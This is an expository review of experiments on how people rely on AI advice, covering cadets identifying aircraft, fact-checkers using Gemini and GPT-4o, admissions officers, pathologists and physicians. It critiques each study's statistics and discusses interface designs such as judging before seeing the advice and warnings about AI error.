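In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets knew considerably more about AI and were more enthusiastic about its uses than the public sample, but more of them worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people.

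Each participant identified ten aircraft, five of them in easier conditions where every feature needed for a correct answer was at least partly visible. The researchers chose at random whether the advice came from the AI or the analyst, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. The figures below cover the AI's advice in the easier conditions.

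| Outcome | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of trials with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of trials where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer, as a share of trials with AI advice | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |

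When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These figures are more informative than rates across all trials, because nobody can follow wrong advice in a trial where the advice is right.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI could explain the difference, but accept that their design cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, since neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who made these errors. Skill at the task could also explain the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public sample 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice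 aircraft are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also all at one American academy, took the survey three years after the public sample, and may have cared more about a task that resembles their future work.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Paying attention to testing is sensible for officers who will have to choose between tested and untested systems, but it could not help in this experiment because the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

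The third row of the table is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. They count 516. The "rejections" therefore probably include trials in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change.

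About half of the 516 trials had correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were in practice, correct advice contradicted them in only roughly 60 trials, far fewer than the 229 that the paper counts as algorithm aversion. The near-identical rates in the two samples are therefore poor evidence that cadets and the public were equally reluctant to accept a correction.

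### Attitudes to AI and the effort of correcting it

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found a closer connection between attitudes and errors than the aircraft experiment did. Their 2,784 American participants extracted greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. The task used pre-annotation, in which people check labels or figures that an AI has already filled in. Participants believed that an AI had suggested the figures, but the researchers controlled the suggestions.

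The researchers asked participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the task, in a seemingly unrelated survey, so that they wouldn't have AI in mind while they worked. They then randomly varied three features of the task: whether the first three of ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether correcting an error took extra work, and whether accuracy earned a bonus.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. Participants who were sceptical of AI noticed more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. The researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so sceptics may also have been more careful people.

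In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against that explanation. They asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from other people. Among participants who thought the guidance came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Trust in humans made no difference among participants who thought the guidance came from people. If the sceptics were simply more careful, we might expect a comparable distrust of humans to have helped in that group too.

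Whether a favourable attitude to AI helps or harms depends on how accurate the particular system is, so neither result means that scepticism is good in itself. The guidance in Pearson and colleagues' study was right only half of the time, which is no better than chance on a choice between two answers, so anyone who trusted it was bound to do worse. The national security forecasters whom Logg and colleagues studied, by contrast, lost accuracy by discounting good advice.

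Participants became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Beck and colleagues had predicted this from survey research, where respondents learn to avoid answers that lead to extra questions. The bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

Institutions often make overruling a system take a little extra work, as Kentucky and Allegheny County did by requiring reasons for some overrides. These rules record why people disagreed and may discourage careless overrides. But accepting the advice requires no explanation, so a tired reviewer can avoid work by agreeing. An agency could remove this incentive by asking for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, including those where the reviewer agreed.

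### When people reject more advice than they wrongly accept

Even allowing for the counting problem in the cadet experiment, there are good reasons to expect people to reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. One is that they answer once before seeing the advice. Keeping that first answer avoids an automation error if the advice is wrong, but counts as algorithm aversion if the advice is right. A participant who never changed an answer would therefore make no automation errors and get the worst possible score for algorithm aversion, even with no opinion about AI. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

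That confidence is often excessive. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that an aircraft is friendly and believes that the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI calls the aircraft an enemy, the odds in favour of her answer fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, which leaves her 69% sure, so she keeps it. But if answers like hers are right only 60% of the time, she should be 27% sure after the AI disagrees, and should switch. She gives the AI's advice the full weight she thinks it deserves, and errs only by overrating her own judgment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found this pattern in an online fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they overestimated the quality of their own information.

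Accurate systems also give people more opportunities to reject good advice. Imagine an aid that gives correct advice on 95 of 100 aircraft. An analyst rejects its advice in 10 of those 95 cases and accepts it in 4 of the 5 cases where it is wrong. She rejects good advice more often than she accepts bad advice, but if her job is to catch the machine's mistakes, she has missed 80% of them.

The totals also don't measure which error does more damage. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification, so algorithm aversion can also be deadly. An analyst who accepts a false "enemy" label could cause the same kind of disaster.

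Errors that people accept from a machine may also do more harm than the same number of independent mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who worked from pre-filled labels made more systematic errors, while people working alone made more random ones. A second reviewer will probably notice if the first misreads a table, but if both accept the same wrong suggestion, their agreement looks like confirmation, and the mistake may go into the data used to train the next system.

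The aircraft experiments are also a mild test of automation bias, because participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas many working systems present the recommendation first. The experiments could not measure omission errors, in which an operator relies on a system for warnings and misses a problem because no alarm sounds. Participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider their answer.

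## Fact-checkers: seeing the AI's verdict or only its evidence

In the aircraft experiments, people probably kept some wrong answers because they overrated their own judgement. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far someone should move towards the AI's answer. It is convenient to apply to fact-checking because researchers can usually establish whether a statement is true.

### Combining two opinions

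Suppose a fact-checker thinks there is a 30% chance that a statement is true, and an AI system estimates 90%. If half of all such statements are true and the two opinions rest on independent evidence, the rule combines them by multiplying the odds:

0.30/0.70 × 0.90/0.10 = 3.86

Odds of 3.86 to 1 are a probability of about 79%. Plain averaging gives 60%, because it fails to account for each opinion being based on evidence that the other lacks. The mistake is easiest to see when the opinions agree. If she and the AI each arrive at 90% independently, the odds are 81 to 1 and she should be almost 99% sure, but averaging leaves her at 90%.

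If true and false statements aren't equally common, she also has to divide by the odds that a typical statement is true, because both opinions already include those odds and multiplying counts them twice. If 65% of statements are true, for example, opinions of 30% and 90% combine to about 67%.

The two opinions are independent here if, among true statements and among false ones separately, the fact-checker is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. They are not independent if both relied on the same web page. If each then gives an estimate of 90%, both estimates rest on the same evidence, and the combined estimate should still be 90%. Independence also fails if some statements are hard for everyone, or if she formed her opinion after seeing the AI's. The less independent the two opinions are, the less the AI's should change her estimate.

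The rule also uses both probabilities as given, so it works only if they are calibrated. Complementarity, where a person and a system together beat the better of the two, is possible only if each is sometimes right where the other is wrong and the final decision makes use of that.

### What to show from an AI's fact-check

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's fact-check people should see. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

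The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to check the sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. For a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, the quotations might give the amount in 100 grams of strawberries and the amount an adult needs each day. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

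The main comparison covers the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's verdict was right for only 60.5% of them. Participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, rated these sentences in separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and nine groups saw different parts of the AI's work. Everyone could search the web, and the groups with help read several warnings that the AI could be wrong.

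The table shows the main results. The figures marked "about" follow from the study's averages and regression results.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
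| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | About 53% | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | About 45% | No clear change |
| Two fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

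Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict did best where the AI was right and worst where it was wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Showing only search results and quotations helped where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. This was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy.

The harm from the fuller displays is better established than the benefit of the quotations. When the AI was wrong, the fuller displays caused a large drop in accuracy that was very unlikely to be due to chance. The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, which is not strong evidence because it was one of nine comparisons with the group that had no help. Quotations were also not significantly better overall than the display that added reasoning and a verdict.

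Carelessness does not seem to explain the harm. Raters spent longer on each sentence with every kind of help than without any. A further test offered double the hourly pay for getting at least 80% of answers right, but raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. They may have read the reasoning and found it convincing. The AI had based it on the quotations it selected, so the screen may have shown nothing that would expose a mistake.

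The AI could quote an accurate source but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who saw only the quotation might still reach the right verdict. Jain and colleagues did not check how often this happened.

The two opposing fact-checks were a simple form of debate. They avoided over-reliance but did not help when the AI was right. The display contained twice as much text as any other, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides, so shorter debates by a model trained to argue both sides might work better.

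### Dividing the sentences by the AI's confidence

The 280 sentences came from the team's other method, in which the AI's verdict stands when its confidence is above 62% and people judge only the rest.

Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. Even a majority vote of several raters was less accurate than the AI. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, nearly 11 points better than the AI. Using the majority vote for these sentences, about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

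The method depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which it was here, and on people's errors being at least partly independent of the AI's. Unaided raters were less accurate where the AI was wrong (61.5%) than where it was right (71.3%), so the errors overlapped, but not enough to remove the advantage. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain is probably slightly smaller on new sentences.

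When people judging the low-confidence sentences also saw search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that further gain probably came from practice, because Jain and colleagues let earlier participants join this round. They later repeated the comparison with more practised raters, who by then averaged 82.7% unaided on all the sentences.

In this last round, dividing the work gave 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, so the benefit of the quotations had almost disappeared. On the low-confidence sentences, individual raters who saw the reasoning, verdict and confidence scored 70.0%, while unaided raters scored 74.1%. A display that helps new staff may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later.

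### Too little effort and too much confidence

The DeepMind raters followed the AI too often where it was unreliable. In their own fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants put in less effort where the AI was reliable, but still followed it too little there.

In a July 2024 experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of which were true. They saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, and could search the web before giving their own. Showing the AI's opinion first is the reverse of cognitive forcing. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification and learned the truth after each statement.

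Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but which did better depended on the probability the AI gave. When it gave 50%, no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have been right more often by following it.

They also took about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. In a second experiment that September, seeing the AI's probability reduced time spent, clicks on a search link and reported use of outside sources by 9-11% on average.

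People can check a statement less carefully because of an AI's verdict and still give that verdict too little weight. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true. A participant glances at one search result instead of reading three, misunderstands it, and answers "false". She searched less because of the AI's confidence, then gave her own weaker evidence too much weight. Searching less may be sensible if the AI is calibrated, since more searching would rarely change which answer she should give.

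To separate the causes, the researchers used a group of cases from the second experiment in which participants did not see the AI's probability for the statement. For each answer participants gave, the researchers calculated how often the statements were true, and took that as the probability the evidence supported. For example, if statements that people put at 10% are true 30% of the time, the evidence behind that answer supports a probability of 30%. The researchers assumed that people who make the same measured effort on similar statements find equally good evidence whether or not they see the AI's probability. This let them estimate what evidence participants had when the AI's probability was visible, and infer how participants combined the two.

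In a simple version of the model, each source has a weight that multiplies the logarithm of its odds, and an ideal reasoner gives both sources a weight of 1 if their evidence is independent. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. With these weights, the fact-checker whose evidence is worth 30% would treat it as about 20%, and the AI's 90% as about 85%. She would end up at 60% instead of 79%, which happens to be the plain average of 30% and 90%.

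The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, correcting the low weight they gave the AI would raise it by only 0.1, and correcting everything would raise it by 2.2. Reduced effort mattered less, and it lowered the quality of people's own evidence mainly for statements the AI rated as probably false. For those statements, that evidence alone would have given the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

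This breakdown is less certain than the finding that people would often have done better by following the AI. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and it assumes everyone combines evidence the same way. The cause may also differ for professionals. An earlier study that Agarwal co-wrote found that radiologists gave the AI a weight of only 0.26 and their own evidence 0.87, so they neglected the AI without being overconfident. Telling people how often they are wrong might help the online participants but would do little for radiologists like these.

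### Which statements to give to people

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should decide each statement. If the AI's calibrated probability is x, the AI alone will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The first experiment showed how often people were right after seeing each value of x. The best policy gives each statement to whichever is more likely to be right, so the AI decides when x is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people decide the rest after seeing x.

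The second experiment tested this policy against four others.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability for each statement | 74.7% |
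| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The AI would have scored 73.3% if it had decided every statement alone. The best policy therefore achieved complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone, but nearly all the gain came from dividing the statements between them. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they were assigned added an insignificant 0.2 points. When people had to decide every statement, seeing the probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, and showing one of three rough probabilities worked as well as showing the exact figure.

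Letting people report their own probability to the AI would not have helped much either. The researchers calculated that a statistical rule combining the participants' answers with the AI's probabilities would have been right 75.3% of the time, barely more often than dividing the work.

The DeepMind quotations at first helped people on cases where the AI was uncertain, while the probabilities in this experiment did not. A quotation can settle the question even when the AI has drawn no firm conclusion from it, but a probability close to 50% gives a fact-checker little information. By the odds rule, an AI probability of 57% should raise a fact-checker's estimate only from 30% to 36%.

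People have less to add when they work with newer models. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best policy would still assign 13.9% of statements to people, but it would be only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. If people saw the AI's probability and decided every case themselves, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the AI's own. The researchers ran no new experiment for these estimates and assumed that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o. They also checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

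The best policy maximizes only accuracy, so it treats all errors as equally bad. Under this policy, the AI would accept a claim with a 72% chance of being true. But a publisher who thinks printing a false claim is three times as bad as holding back a true one should hold that claim back, because their threshold for printing is 75%.

### Explanations and displayed confidence in other tasks

In tasks other than fact-checking, too, it is hard for a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which expresses them in units of the typical spread between results.

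On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment in their collection shows the pattern in two tasks where the AI alone scored 73%. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

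Combining people and AI also worked less well for choosing between fixed options than for creating something, such as a text or an image. The average for creative tasks was positive but could have been due to chance, because it was based on only 34 results. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the collection offers little evidence on dividing the work as the two fact-checking teams did.

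Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing explanations or the AI's confidence, and suggest that researchers give these features less attention. That conclusion may be too strong, because the results varied widely between experiments and an average over all kinds of explanation could hide some that help and others that harm. An overall accuracy figure can also hide opposite effects when the AI is right and when it is wrong, as the DeepMind experiment showed.

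Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied three tasks where the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Explaining an AI's wrong advice can make people both less and more likely to follow it. In an online experiment with 200 people who classified prices, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found that greater transparency was directly associated with people less often abandoning a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility, and both beliefs were associated with abandoning correct answers more often. The evidence for this indirect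 effect is weaker because the experiment varied the explanations but not the beliefs.

Whether people get an explanation may matter less than what it lets them check. Jain and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the idea that people often over-rely on AI because they weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking easy. A user can compare a quotation about vitamin C with a claim about strawberries in seconds, but a list of factors that raised a risk score gives them no easy way to tell whether the score is right. The quotations did not save the DeepMind raters time overall, but they may have made each check more useful and encouraged raters to do more of them.

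Raters who saw the verdict with the AI's confidence in it still did significantly worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong, even though that confidence was never above 62% on the sentences in the main comparison and the display described such figures as low. Adding confidence to the quotations, reasoning and verdict made little difference. The probabilities in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had more influence, but there the probability was the advice itself, with no separate verdict.

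### Two scores for the same college applicant

A displayed confidence figure describes a model's uncertainty about its own answer, but an equally good model might give a different answer. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether these arbitrary differences between models affect experts' decisions. Their experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021-22 admissions cycle.

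The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that differed only in which past years of admissions data they learned from. Each gave applicants a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.5 points. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers. The officers did not know which model the score came from, and the screen did not show that the other model disagreed.

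Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error runs from a slight decrease to an increase of about 1.1 points, which would make an applicant roughly a quarter more likely to be admitted. Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects, which is some evidence against a strong influence.

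Algorithm aversion may not explain the officers' apparent indifference. The models predicted the university's past decisions from material in the application. The officers read the same material, along with recommendation letters the models did not have. The score was therefore far from an independent second opinion, and the odds rule gives little extra weight to evidence a person has already counted.

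The experiment does not test whether officers would decide differently if they knew how uncertain the scores were. To test that, the university would have had to show some officers both scores, or a range, and compare their decisions with those of officers who saw a single number.

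## Doctors and unreliable diagnostic AI: judging first, warnings and noticing errors

The admissions experiment did not record what officers thought of an applicant before they saw a score, so it could not show which officers had changed their minds because of it. Medical researchers often ask doctors to judge a case before showing them an AI's advice. They can then count how often doctors switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and how often from a wrong answer to a right one.

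### Counting harmful and helpful switches

When a doctor and an AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them is right. The case can then end in four ways.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Doctor's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice rejected |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch |
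| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed correction |

The rate of harmful switching is

harmful switches / cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong

and the rate of helpful switching is

helpful switches / cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right.

Unlike an agreement rate, these two rates separate the mistakes that the AI's advice caused from those it corrected.

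Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, applied measures of this kind to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but its influence on the quality of decisions varied widely and was greatest for X-rays. For MRI scans, clinicians tended to hold on to their own wrong answers. The odds ratio comparing missed corrections with helpful switches, which equals 1 when the two are equally common, was 6.94. A hospital that saw only a high agreement rate and told its doctors to be more sceptical could worsen this tendency to hold on to wrong answers.

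### Pathologists with and without a countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted switches in the study of tumour cells that Jovchevski and colleagues cite as evidence of strong automation bias. The study had 28 experts, just over half of them with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without AI, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen.

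Pathologists make these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common test. If a pathologist puts a sample above the minimum when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Underestimates usually do less harm.

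The experts made 38 harmful switches and 29 helpful ones. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 assisted estimates and report a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6-11% in earlier medical studies. But the 560 include many cases where a harmful switch was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If, for example, the AI gave wrong advice to an expert who had been right in only 95 cases, the experts would have followed it in 40% of them.

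The AI did bring the estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. This is compatible with the excess of harmful switches, because moving from 24% to 26% can count as a switch, while a large improvement that doesn't cross 25% does not. Both results are weakened because the AI round always came second and nobody repeated the task without AI. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, so some would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second look anyway.

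A countdown gave participants ten seconds for half the images in each round. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, and the researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. With so few cases and such variable errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

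There is better evidence that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI in general. The researchers used a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The reliance measure always lies between 0 and 1, and it averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without. It doesn't distinguish between moving toward the AI's estimate and moving away from it. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40%, and her final estimate is 25%, her reliance is 5/20, or 0.25. If she moves away from the AI to 10%, her reliance is 10/40, which is also 0.25. However, a regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without.

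Rosbach and colleagues call this pull towards the AI's number anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a figure one has been shown. A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging two equally good, independent estimates gives each a weight of one half. The stronger evidence of bias is that experts also moved towards the AI's number when doing so made their estimates worse, although they moved less.

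### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing came from medicine, where it includes checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. It is based on the theory that people make most decisions with quick, effortless thinking, so they form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of examining each suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 Americans recruited online, who were not doctors.

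Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Those in the cognitive forcing groups had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

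| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did much better. Across all questions, forcing made no real difference to accuracy. Judging from the averages, people in the forcing groups were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting wrong advice does more damage than rejecting good advice.

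The three forms did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. Green and Chen's bail and loan experiments are better evidence for answering first, since participants did best when they did so.

According to Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (an average of 2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither of those differences was statistically significant. The main support for the claim is a correlation: the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. People may dislike having to think, or those who trust an AI may follow more of its mistakes. Either way, a hospital that chooses software by asking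 staff which version they prefer could end up with the one that leads to more errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For people who enjoy it less, the figures were 6% and 3%, not a significant difference. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, so any unequal benefit was limited to the harder part of the task.

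### Physicians whose AI got worse

A randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* (November 2026) found no benefit from judging first. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the study, gives its main figures. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI, whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

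Neely reports that forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the final block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

The AI was wrong in all of the final cases, so every correct answer meant that a physician had rejected its advice. The physicians did this in more than half of those cases. Most of them still did not report that the AI had deteriorated, so doctors can doubt one answer after another without concluding that the system has failed.

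Some arithmetic shows why the conclusion is hard to reach. Suppose a physician working alone would be right 80% of the time, each sound has two possible classifications, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right with probability r, they disagree with probability

0.80 × (1 − r) + 0.20 × r.

The doctor would disagree with the AI in 26% of cases when it is 90% reliable, 44% at 60%, 50% at 50% and 80% at 0%. In ten cases, she would expect two or three disagreements at first and four or five after the AI's reliability drops from 90% to 60%. A difference that small often happens by chance, and she might also attribute it to harder cases or her own mistakes. She will notice even fewer disagreements if she sees the AI's answer first and lets it influence hers.

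A hospital is better able than an individual doctor to detect a failing system. Over 1,000 such cases, disagreements would rise from about 260 to about 440, which chance could not explain. But the hospital can count disagreements only if doctors record their own answers before seeing the AI's. Judging first could therefore help the hospital even if it does not help the individual doctor. Neely also suggests that organisations mix cases with known errors into the work and measure how many the reviewers catch.

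### Why judging first helped in one study and not the other

Recording a first answer protects people only if that answer is usually better than the advice. In the meal experiment, people could check the AI by looking at the plate. On the questions the AI got wrong, they picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without it, so their own first answer was often worth keeping. Heart sounds are harder to check. In the final block the researchers also made the audio and visual cues contradict each other, so a physician's first answer may have been based on misleading evidence.

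Another difference is that the AI in the meal experiment was right about 75% of the time throughout, while the physicians' AI was right 90% of the time at first and then deteriorated. Physicians who recorded their own answers and then repeatedly saw the AI confirm them might have come to trust it more than those who never made the comparison. This is speculation, but it would explain why judging first did not help after the AI deteriorated.

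Chance is another possible explanation. A gap of 13 percentage points between two groups is not strong evidence in a study of only 48 physicians, and Neely gives no margin of error for it. The study is a reason to doubt that judging first works for every task, but it does not show that judging first does harm. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems would. The researchers call their findings initial evidence.

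### Warning people about errors

Adding a warning to a product is easier than changing the order of work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings in three experiments with members of the public and students. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether images contained more dark or light cells.

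An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of the first 60 images. It was wrong about all ten images with one particular mix of colours, in which the majority colour made up 60%. Participants then diagnosed 25 more images without the AI. The table shows how often participants were wrong about the mix that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
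|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | About 17% | About 14% |
| 2 | No warning | About 30% | About 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
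| 3 | The same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the advice was wrong did significantly better than those who read nothing about accuracy, but only in the second half of the phase with AI, and students who read that 80% was correct did not do significantly better than those who read nothing. Vicente and Matute therefore recommend stressing an AI's errors instead of its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak because the two groups given accuracy information did not differ significantly from each other.

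The general warning in the second experiment cut errors by almost half. In the third, the same warning had no significant effect while the AI was on. The task was easy enough that people without AI were wrong only 4% of the time, so nearly all the errors in the other two groups came from following the AI. The two experiments' procedures were almost identical, which suggests the benefit in the second was unreliable.

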